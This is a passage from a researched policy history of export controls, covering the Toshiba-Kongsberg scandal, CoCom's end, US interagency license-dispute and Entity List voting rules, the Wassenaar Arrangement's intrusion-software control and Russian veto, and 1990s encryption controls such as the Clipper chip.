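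Nobody had hidden the destination, and a single inspection at the dock might have exposed the sale. But MITI alone handled Japanese export licenses, and none of its inspectors noticed that the machine exported was not the one on the license. Norway had six officials overseeing its licensing system, while Commerce's licensing office in Washington had 488.

American critics of the US system had admired Japan's arrangement. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* contrasted Washington's many competing agencies with MITI, which managed with a twentieth of the staff. A second Japanese ministry might have added scrutiny, but only if MITI had to take its objections into account. In an earlier case, Japan's Defense Agency suggested that the Soviet Union could use a giant floating dock for military purposes, but MITI allowed the sale.

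Accounts of how the sale was discovered differ. Japanese officials said Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody paid, and Kumagai allegedly wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. In both accounts, the licensing system contributed little. When the Japanese government first investigated, Toshiba Machine employees filed more false reports, and the public learned of the sale only when a Detroit newspaper reported it in April 1987.

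The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) gives the chronology of the punishments that quickly followed. Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and residences on 30 April. In May the Japanese government barred the company from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London estimated that the ban cost the company more than $100 million in business, several times the price of the machines. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned in July. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and set up a framework for its ministries to consult one another. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, but most of the suspects escaped charges because of a two-year limit on prosecuting export violations.

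Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba for up to five years. The Reagan administration objected that this would invite retaliation and give the allies less reason to cooperate. Hundreds of American electronics companies also lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba's parts and products. The 1988 trade act was milder. It banned imports only from the two subsidiaries responsible for the sale, and barred the parent companies from US government contracts for three years.

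Toshiba Machine was far from the only offender. A Norwegian police inquiry found that 140 Kongsberg computer controls had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most had gone to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own milling equipment and re-exported them during a decade when the embargo appeared intact.

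### How much damage the sale did

An anonymous Pentagon official told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*) that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it is hard to treat any of them as a measurement.

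The main objection concerns timing. Japanese defense experts said that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before any of the machines arrived. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it highly unlikely that the machines had quieted the newest submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes. The Soviets had launched these by mid-1984, and Kumagai said that the machines were not fully tested until that autumn. He also said that two of them were in a shipyard that built only surface vessels. But Kumagai was not a disinterested witness, since he had arranged the deal and allegedly tried to profit from exposing it. According to other accounts, two of the machines were in place by the end of 1983.

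Toshiba also said in its defense that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. An American official replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The official was wrong if the submarines began to get quieter around 1980.

The Soviets had also reduced engine vibration and the noise of cooling pumps, which no propeller-making machine could have done. Polmar still expected the machines to cause trouble later, because they would let the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply. The evidence supports a serious breach whose effects mostly lay in the future, but not charging Toshiba with the whole cost of quieter Soviet submarines.

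### The end of CoCom

The scandal made CoCom stricter for a while. At a special meeting in July 1987, members promised better enforcement, and Japan kept its tougher system. But in 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, the members cut back the industrial list and began to replace it with a shorter "core list". The National Academies credited strong presidential leadership for the American role in these changes. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, according to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

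CoCom's unanimity rule could protect the embargo only while at least one member wanted to keep it. For most of CoCom's history, that member had been the United States. The rule was still in place in the early 1990s, but by then Washington was itself pushing for looser controls and trying to help the new Russian government.

Other explanations for CoCom's end fit less well. Trade interests and suppliers outside CoCom had pressed for looser controls since the 1950s, and they had eroded the embargo without ending it. Members could leave easily because they had signed no treaty, but that had also been true in 1950. Treating some communist countries more leniently than others did not end the committee either. West German officials warned in 1979 that CoCom might disintegrate if it favored China over the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies, members agreed in 1985 to handle requests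 for China faster, yet CoCom lasted until 1994.

The threat that every member recognized disappeared between 1989 and 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1979 that the allies tolerated CoCom because they feared the military risks of doing without it. That fear never produced agreement on dual-use items, but it was enough to keep fifteen or so governments in CoCom, even when it eased during détente.

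Some of the controls outlasted the committee. Many members kept their national restrictions until 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. This looser system targeted no single adversary and let each government make its own licensing decisions.

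## The 1995 license-dispute order and the Entity List's voting rules

When CoCom closed in 1994, the American departments still had no reliable way to settle their disputes over licenses. President Clinton created one on 5 December 1995 by signing *Executive Order 12981*. Any later president could have revoked the order alone, but none has. It remains in force, with some amendments, after five changes of party in the White House. Presidents may have kept it because it takes little power from them, since the last appeal goes to them.

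### From application to president

Suppose an American company applies to sell precision measuring machines to a factory in China. Defense thinks the factory makes missile parts, and Commerce doesn't. BIS registers the application on day 0 and sends it to State, Defense and Energy by day 9. They have 10 days to ask for anything missing from the file and 30 days to recommend approval or denial, which takes the case to day 39. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support it. If it omits those citations or doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection.

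If Defense objects in time, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Under BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, the company may argue its case there in person. The four departments send representatives, as do the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, which have no vote. In most cases the departments' votes are only advisory, and the committee's chair, a BIS employee, decides alone by day 53.

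Defense then has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP). A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal. ACEP, made up of assistant secretaries from the same departments, decides by majority vote within 11 days, by day 69. If Defense loses again, the Secretary of Defense has 5 days to take the case to the Export Administration Review Board, where cabinet secretaries also decide by majority vote within 11 days, by day 85. The Secretary then has 5 days to write to the president.

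These stages add up to the 90 days the order allows. The president has no deadline. The process can also take much longer because the clock stops while the company answers questions, American officials check the buyer, and State seeks assurances from the buyer's government.

About 1 percent of license applications reach the Operating Committee, and departments appeal 5 to 10 percent of its decisions to ACEP. Cases rarely reach the Review Board. This account comes from Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021 and then joined a law firm, in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. At those rates, the 37,943 applications that BIS processed in 2023 would have produced about 380 committee cases and 19 to 38 appeals.

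The other 99 percent ended in agreement only in the sense that nobody objected. The order lets a department tell Commerce that it doesn't want to see certain types of application, so for some licenses the other departments' consent is just an earlier decision not to review applications of that type.

### One chair and four votes

Critics in Congress complain that Commerce has both a vote on the committee and one of its employees as chair. The table assumes that they are right and that the chair always does what Commerce recommends. Each of the four departments can be for or against a license, so there are sixteen combinations. The table compares the chair's decisions with those of a majority rule under which the chair only breaks ties. Where a cell has one word, both rules give the same result.

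| State | Defense | Energy | Commerce for | Commerce against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | For | Approved | Chair denies, majority approves |
| For | For | Against | Approved | Denied |
| For | Against | For | Approved | Denied |
| Against | For | For | Approved | Denied |
| For | Against | Against | Approved | Denied |
| Against | For | Against | Approved | Denied |
| Against | Against | For | Approved | Denied |
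| Against | Against | Against | Chair approves, majority denies | Denied |

The majority rule changes the result in only two of the sixteen combinations of votes, those where Commerce stands alone. Six others are ties, which Commerce still wins. When Commerce stands alone, the other three departments can already reverse its decision by appealing to ACEP, as long as their assistant secretaries vote the way their staff did. An appeal doesn't help a department on the losing side of a tie because, according to Kim, a tie at ACEP leaves the chair's decision in place.

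Ties are possible partly by accident. Clinton's order had five voting members, so a full panel could not split evenly. State absorbed one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in 1999, which left four.

A majority rule would change who has to appeal. At present, State, Defense and Energy together can lose to Commerce unless one of them gets a senior official to sign an appeal within 5 days. The majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that analysts often cannot finish reviewing a complicated application in that time. Under a majority rule, Commerce would have to appeal instead, and it would probably lose.

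Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon export control analyst whom the House staff consulted, proposed going further by treating a tie as a denial and barring the departments from appealing a majority vote to deny. If the chair always followed Commerce, his proposal would change five of the sixteen results, since Commerce would also lose the three ties in which it favors a license.

All of this assumes that the chair sides with Commerce, an assumption Kim rejects. Kim describes the chair as a civil servant who, like a judge, applies the regulations to the facts to keep politics out of individual cases. On this view, a department that thinks the result is bad policy should try to change the regulation. Such a chair might side with any department that stands alone. The majority rule would then restrain the chair in all eight three-to-one splits, and it would sometimes overturn a correct reading of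 the regulations.

### What the chair actually did

BIS gave the House committee figures for three fiscal years, all from Kim's time as chair.

| Fiscal year | Cases before the committee | Decided without consensus | Decided against the majority | Appealed to ACEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 23 | 18 |

The chair went against most of the departments in 60 of 1,042 cases, or about 6 percent. A binding majority vote at this stage could have changed at most about 20 decisions a year, while BIS was processing tens of thousands of applications.

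The House staff stressed that decisions without consensus had risen by 60 percent, from 112 to 179. Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, mistook this growth rate for a share when he said on the House floor that "60 percent of the time, they ignored everybody else's objections" (Congressional Record, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, 2024). Among the decisions made without consensus, the share that went against the majority fell from 16 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2019.

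Kim's account doesn't entirely match the figures either. Kim wrote in October 2021 that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years had followed unanimous recommendations, but in 2019 nearly half had not. Kim may have meant 2020 and 2021. Kim also wrote that the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or the regulations didn't support it. Outsiders can't check this because the deliberations are secret, and Kim was defending Kim's own decisions.

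About a third of the chair's decisions without consensus were denials. As the departments disagreed more often, the chair's approvals without consensus rose from 66 licenses in 2018 to 123 in 2019, while such denials stayed almost level, at 48 and 47.

The small number of appeals is harder to interpret. In 2019 the chair overruled the majority 23 times, but the departments appealed only 18 decisions of any kind. Unless some appeals were counted in the next fiscal year, at least five of the 23 decisions were never appealed. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, thought the low numbers showed that the departments were mostly content. The Republican staff blamed the deadlines. Both explanations fit the figures, and only interviews with the officials who chose not to appeal could distinguish between them.

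### The bill to require a majority

The U.S. Code already provides that the committee "may" decide by majority vote in disputes over three kinds of technology: the hot sections of jet engines, commercial communications satellites, and emerging or foundational technology. McCormick's bill, H.R. 6602, would have changed "may" to "shall" and added all disputes over exports to Russia and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The bill defined the embargoed countries by the list in force on the day before enactment, so the majority rule would still have applied to China if a later president had lifted the embargo.

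*Markup of Various Measures* (2025), the transcript of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's December 2023 session, shows that Democrats asked for the clause letting the chair break ties. Without it, the six tied combinations would have had no result. Meeks had worried that a mandatory vote would send many more cases to ACEP and slow everything down. He also argued that the bill was unnecessary because any single department could already block a decision. That overstates a department's power, because one that keeps losing three to one can delay a license for several weeks but cannot stop it unless the president agrees.

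Kim's best-known argument against reform, that one agency should not dominate the process, was aimed at a 2021 amendment that Kim said would have let any one agency's views prevail. McCormick's bill gives no department that power, so this objection does not apply to it. Kim's concern about consistency does apply. A chair who acts as a judge is supposed to treat similar applications alike, but four voting officials don't have to explain why they approved an application in May after denying a similar one in March. Kim also pointed out that denying a license for something the buyer can easily get elsewhere only moves the sale to a foreign competitor. A majority might still consider this, but it would not be required to.

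The House passed H.R. 6602 by voice vote on 19 March 2024. The Senate sent it to its banking committee, the last step listed in The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602*. McCormick reintroduced the same text in March 2026 as H.R. 7962 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Export Dispute Resolution Act*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

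The full House had not voted on the bill by late May, according to wtfvote.us' *Export Dispute Resolution Act*. In June McCormick offered the text again as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House doesn't vote on every amendment its members offer, so the defense bill may not include the text. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but Congress had not yet enacted it.

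On the day of the 44 to 0 vote, the same committee split 25 to 19 over H.R. 8036, a much broader bill that would let the Secretary of State, Defense or Energy put proposed export control rules before the Review Board. Clinton's order guarantees the other departments a vote on license appeals, but not on the rules that decide which exports need a license.

BIS also classifies products, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee staff complained that the other departments cannot appeal its classifications. If BIS decides that a product needs no license, those departments have no application to dispute. The staff reported that nearly 98 percent of the controlled items exported to China in 2020 went without a license. A president can also settle a question before the departments finish arguing about it. For example, the Trump administration reportedly approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to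 China over objections.

### What the reviewers could see

Interagency votes are less useful when reviewers haven't seen all the relevant information. When GAO audited the license process in June 2025, it found that the departments used several computer systems that did not share everything. BIS handles applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense Department system. It stores background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that only a few reviewers can access.

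When the departments disagree, BIS emails the relevant information to all of them before the committee meets, so reviewers sometimes recommended denial just to get it. Some of the disputes in the House figures may have started this way. If so, the figures make the departments look more divided than they were, and reviewers were using the dispute process to get information that a shared database could provide more easily.

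Defense accused BIS of removing agreed conditions from seven licenses for buyers in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS justified the removals with a November 2014 memorandum on which conditions belong in a license. Defense officials replied that the leaders of both agencies had agreed that the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions on its own. The officials also weren't sure the other departments had ever accepted the memorandum.

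BIS told GAO that in 2023 it had agreed to send such conflicts to the dispute process instead of removing the conditions itself. GAO noted that this may not solve the problem, because the seven licenses had already been through that process. GAO found no rule that clearly made a committee agreement binding on the office that issues the license.

Staffing also affects how closely officials review each case. BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. A new office that screens foreign risks in information technology took 104 of the 182 extra positions, and enforcement took 76. Licensing gained one position, while applications per licensing position rose from about 114 in 2013 to about 174 a decade later. The number of parties BIS added to the Entity List each year rose from 185 to 465. BIS had last made a bureau-wide workforce plan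 in 2016, and its officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used it after fiscal 2017.

GAO recommended that BIS plan its staffing, give reviewers easy access to the relevant information, consult the other departments before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance for conditions. Commerce accepted all four.

### Getting on and off the Entity List

The government uses different voting rules to decide which foreign organizations go on the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, adds an organization by majority vote. It needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, according to BIS's published procedures.

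BIS first wrote this procedure into its regulations in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008), after companies commenting on the draft asked for more information about how listing would work. The draft had referred to parties that "BIS has reasonable cause to believe" were acting against American interests. The final rule dropped the mention of BIS to make clear that the interagency committee would decide.

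The same committee uses the opposite voting rules for validated end users, foreign companies that the government approves in advance to receive certain items without a license for each shipment. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to grant this status but needs only a majority to revoke it. Both sets of rules make restriction easier than relaxation, rather than simply protecting whatever is already in place. If Defense alone objects, a listed company stays on the list and an applicant for validated status does not receive it.

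The committee must be unanimous to remove a company from the Entity List, but this gives each department a weaker veto than the kind that, in Tsebelis's theory, keeps a policy in place after most of the players have changed their minds. A department that is unhappy with the committee's vote can appeal to ACEP, then to the Review Board and then to the president. ACEP and the Board decide by majority, and the regulation expressly allows their decisions to take effect without unanimity. Three departments that want a company off the list can therefore overcome a fourth by appealing. The unanimity rule still delays the removal and forces political appointees to take responsibility for it.

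Adding a company can be slow too, even though it takes only a majority. The committee must vote within 30 days after its chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal, but the published procedure sets no deadline for circulating it. House Foreign Affairs Committee staff complained that only the chair can bring a listing to a vote. They cited Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese state-owned memory chip maker that BIS listed in 2022, nearly two years after the House committee's leading Republican first asked for the listing. In April 2026 the House committee voted 44 to 0 for H.R. 8169, which would speed up the handling of proposals to change the list.

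A listed company has little chance of getting off the list through the courts. Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary grounds for challenging a regulation, and the House staff knew of no Chinese company that had won a case over its listing. Evasion weakens the list more than lawsuits do. At the time of the House report, a listing usually named companies but not their subsidiaries. SenseTime, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance equipment, told investors that its listing had caused no material harm, and its lawyer believed the restrictions covered only its Beijing company. Huawei, a telecommunications company BIS listed in 2019, sold its phone brand Honor, which stayed off the list.

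Listed companies can also buy under a license, and the unanimity rule does not apply to licensing decisions. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for suppliers to Huawei and $40 billion for suppliers to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. These figures are ceilings on shipments, so actual sales may have been much lower. Huawei's entry also set a presumption of denial only for items that could support 5G networks, which left BIS free to approve much other equipment.

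Neither the 2018 Act nor the regulations define a presumption of denial, so each department interprets the term in its own way. The House staff described a dispute over a license to supply a company on the list for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. State was worried about the sale, but Commerce and Defense argued that the goods had nothing to do with the reason for the listing, and BIS approved the license.

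## The Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996: consensus on lists, national choice on licenses

The American departments also have to agree among themselves before the United States can negotiate control lists with other governments. Since 1996 the United States has done much of this negotiating through CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine. Any member can veto a change to the shared lists but, unlike a CoCom member, cannot veto another member's sale.

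### What members decide together and alone

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) requires members to make all decisions by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Members promise to control everything on two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use items, but each government decides alone whether to license a particular sale. The promise is political, and no court can enforce it. The founders also declared that the Arrangement was not directed against any state, which allowed Russia to join.

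If the United States refuses to license a machine tool for a factory in China, which is not a member, Germany may still approve the same sale by a German company. Germany only has to notify the other members within 60 days that it has approved a transaction "essentially identical" to one that a partner refused in the past three years.

Even this duty is hard to apply to most dual-use items. Members report individual refusals only for the more sensitive part of the list, and those reports are supposed to name the buyer. For everything else, they report total refusals twice a year. The suggested contents of these reports include the destination, the item and the number of units, but not the buyer, so German officials could not easily tell whether Washington had refused the same sale. Members also don't have to report sales to other members, so for the 26 years before the invasion of Ukraine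 they didn't have to report sales to Russia.

### Intrusion software, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a member government proposed a control on commercial hacking tools, which repressive governments were using to spy on their own people. The members adopted the control in December 2013. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), Wolf, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, gave the products of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France as examples of what the control was meant to cover.

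Wassenaar's members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to enter a device covertly and take or change data, or make the device follow an outsider's instructions. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, since otherwise anyone with an infected phone might have exported it by forwarding an email. The technology entry caused much of the trouble, because engineers repairing a flaw often need to know exactly how an attacker would exploit it, and a detailed explanation of that can count as technology for developing intrusion software.

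Commerce, State and Defense had all agreed to the control before the American delegation accepted it, according to Wolf's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), the record of a January 2016 hearing. The Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian networks, gave technical advice, but Wolf did not list it among the departments whose agreement was required.

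Before the United States agreed to the proposal, Commerce had also shown it to its technical advisory committees, whose members are industry volunteers, and they did not object. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec testified that, as far as the company knew, no cybersecurity firm sat on those committees. McGuire also understood that the Wassenaar members had later adopted different wording from the version the committees saw.

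Officials at Commerce began to worry when they drafted the American regulation. BIS normally issues a Wassenaar control as a final rule, but in May 2015 it published this one as a proposal and asked for comments, a step Wolf called "unprecedented". It received more than 260 comments, nearly all negative. Symantec, which had needed fewer than a dozen export licenses, expected to need at least 1,000 new ones.

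Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a case in which a researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch firm, found a flaw in VMware's products. The team handling the report was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. By Mulholland's count, the report would have needed licenses from Poland to the Netherlands, from both countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada. It would have needed several more inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export.

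These companies had an interest in avoiding licenses, but Homeland Security also wanted the departments to reconsider the rule. The best evidence against the companies was that 31 of the 41 members had already put the control into effect, apparently without controversy. Mulholland replied that those countries had little security industry to harm. But more than half of the flaws that outsiders reported to VMware in 2015 came from people in Wassenaar countries, and Mulholland thought most of those reports would have required a license. Since the reports still arrived, either the other governments were reading the control narrowly or researchers were ignoring it.

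The control did not clearly stop sales of the tools it was aimed at, either. Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft testified that Italy had licensed Hacking Team to keep selling its software, and that Hacking Team's leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. Goodwin gave no dates, so some of those sales may have come before the license.

About 125 members of Congress wrote to the national security adviser to object to the rule. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) reported that Ann Ganzer, the State Department official who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, told the January 2016 hearing that with the information now available, "clearly we would have negotiated differently". Each member made its own licensing decisions, so the United States could have written a loose rule, but that would not have helped a Polish researcher who needed permission from Warsaw. Changing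 the Wassenaar text required the consent of all 41 members, including the 31 that saw no problem.

American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 and got most of what the companies wanted. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the new text covered "command and control" tools, a narrower category than before. It exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

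BIS issued the American rule almost four years later, as an interim final rule in October 2021. A new exception let exporters send the controlled tools to most countries without a license. They still needed one for many government buyers in countries of security concern, and they could not use the exception if they had reason to know that the tool would be used on a system without its owner's permission. The rule thus depended more on who would use a tool, and how, than the 2015 proposal had. BIS received twelve comments on the rule and postponed its effective date to 7 March 2022, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2022). It made the rule final that May.

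Because consultation came late, the United States still lacked the control more than eight years after agreeing to adopt it. American officials also needed 40 other governments to approve a correction that a few security engineers could probably have suggested in 2013. Meanwhile, the confusion hurt companies. McGuire said that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what the control required there. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department was concerned about the diplomatic effects, and told the hearing that the United States had to uphold its own commitments if it wanted others to uphold theirs.

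All three departments agreed on the first version, but that did little to help it last because they had all misread it in the same way. Ganzer and Wolf both said they had thought the control was narrow. The revised version has lasted longer. Officials under Obama reopened the text, Trump's officials finished the negotiation, and Biden's issued the rule. This is some evidence that career staff can sustain a control through changes of party, though by 2021 it required so little of companies that few had reason to oppose it.

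### Russia's veto

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two Wassenaar members at war with each other. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reported that the invasion severely affected the Arrangement's work that year. In a later review, SIPRI found that a Russian veto had stopped several additions to the control lists.

The deadlock was never complete. SIPRI recorded at least limited updates to the lists in 2023, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported that members updated them again in Vienna in December 2025. Russia presumably allowed changes it did not mind. The Arrangement was also slow because its full membership normally meets once a year.

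Admitting a new member also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* cites a Radio Free Europe report that Russia was preventing Montenegro, a NATO member, from joining. The founding text contains no procedure for expelling a member, and if expulsion requires consensus as other decisions do, Russia could block its own expulsion.

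In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR (2024) reported the discussions, drawing on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But the Arrangement lets members control more than its list requires, so governments did not need a new organization to control new items. Several added their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking tools.

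### Matching controls outside the list

The United States did the same on a larger scale on 6 September 2024, when BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and technology, and industrial 3D printing. BIS had worked these out with other governments, although Wassenaar had not adopted them. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024), called the result a new "plurilateral control regime", meaning one among some governments rather than all.

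An American firm needs a license to export one of the listed quantum computers to any country unless an exception applies. The main exception, License Exception IEC ("implemented export controls"), covers buyers in countries that have adopted an equivalent control on the same item. BIS lists the eligible items and countries in a table on its website. If a friendly country has not yet matched the control, the firm must apply for a license, but BIS presumes approval. According to Arnold & Porter, these friendly countries are Wassenaar's members except Russia, Malta and some others. BIS presumes denial for China and reviews applications for most other countries case by case.

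The three arrangements divide the decisions differently:

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Matching controls of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an item to the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree | Each government decides for itself |
| Selling the most sensitive items to a target country | Every member must agree | Each government decides for itself | Each government decides for itself |
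| Main targets | Communist countries | None named | China and other countries of concern |

The exception gives a government a reason to adopt the same control, because its companies can then buy the American product without a license. Close allies gain less, mostly reduced paperwork and waiting, since they could expect approval anyway. The Export Control Reform Act still requires the United States to seek to add such items to the multilateral list, where Russia can block the addition.

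European governments also introduced national controls. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and Britain among them, and attributes the trend to the difficulty of reaching consensus. National lists have a drawback within a single market, since a firm might need a license in one country but not in another. The European Union's update of its common list, which took effect on 15 November 2025 according to Mondaq, addressed part of this problem by including items that EU countries had undertaken to control as Wassenaar members even though Wassenaar had not listed them.

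The European Commission announced another such update in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It combined the changes that Wassenaar and two other groups had agreed in 2025 with more of these additional commitments. The new entries included some advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. They were to take effect after a two-month review by the EU's Council and Parliament. Britain updated its lists through regulations due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' copy of the government's *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

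### Does lasting by requiring little count?

The Arrangement turned thirty in July 2026, having lasted through five changes of party in the White House. The simplest explanation for its survival is that members cannot veto one another's sales, so a government that dislikes its partners' views on licensing has little reason to leave.

CoCom required more of its members than Wassenaar does and still lasted 44 years, but its members all feared the Soviet Union. Wassenaar's members have no common adversary, and most of them now aim export controls at Russia, which is itself a member. If Wassenaar had required its members' consent for each sale, it probably would not have survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its low demands seem to have helped keep it together, as the Soviet threat did for CoCom.

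The lists still matter because most members write them into national law, which is why the fight over intrusion software was fierce. SIPRI notes that a growing number of non-members apply them too. Removing an item also requires consensus, so neither Russia nor the United States can delete an old entry alone. On paper, the entries from before 2022 are about as secure as an international control can be.

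The effect of the controls is much less secure, because each government decides how strictly to license. Italy, for example, could apply the intrusion-software control and still license Hacking Team. A list that changes slowly also covers less of what matters each year, as new products appear that fit none of its entries. The Arrangement has therefore survived political change better than it has kept its controls effective.

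The workarounds still depend partly on the Arrangement. The EU adds the extra items to its common list as commitments that its countries made as Wassenaar members, and the experts who draft new entries still meet there. But no veto protects the controls that Russia kept off the Wassenaar list, so any government can repeal its own without asking the others.

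## Encryption controls in the 1990s: a control that agencies defended and then gave up

In 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most US export controls on strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Security agencies had defended the controls for years. Bill Clinton had kept them when he succeeded a Republican president in 1993, so they had already survived a change of party.

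### Weak keys for export

An encryption key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used 56 bits.

For most of the Cold War, American law treated encryption as a munition. The State Department licensed exports on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compared State's rules with those of the Commerce Department, which had 120 days to decide and had to consider whether foreign companies sold the same product. State had no deadline, could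 refuse a license on very general grounds and could ignore foreign products.

According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the NSA and Commerce agreed in 1992 with RSA Data Security, a software company, to quickly approve products with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's experts found no technical basis for the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit probably satisfied neither side, because a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but even weak encryption would hamper the NSA if enough people used it. The agency's equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording.

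The limit on what companies could sell widely, without a license for each customer, then moved three times:

| From | Longest key | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved encryption methods |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A promise to develop products with a spare key for the police |
| Late 1998 | 56 bits | One technical review |
| January 2000 | Any length | One technical review, with stricter rules for sales to governments |

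Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But a typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans could buy. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the effect abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that exported its products, so they were not neutral, but a government document supports their claim. In February 1993 the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department sent the National Security Council a joint paper, which FBI director Sessions forwarded in *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993). The agencies wrote that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this required legislation.

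### The Clipper chip

Clinton instead chose a voluntary scheme, which he launched in April 1993 with the White House's directive *Public Encryption Management* (1993). Its centerpiece was the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. At the start of a call, the chip also sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with a second key that the government held. Two agencies, one in Commerce and one in the Treasury, each kept half of the second key. With legal authority for a wiretap, the police could obtain both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen. In return, companies could export Clipper products freely.

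AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011) recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone device that used DES, until the government persuaded it to switch and promised to buy a large number at more than $1,000 each. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. A more basic problem was that criminals had no reason to buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. Industry also refused to let federal agencies hold its keys, and in July 1994 the administration agreed to look for a system with private key holders.

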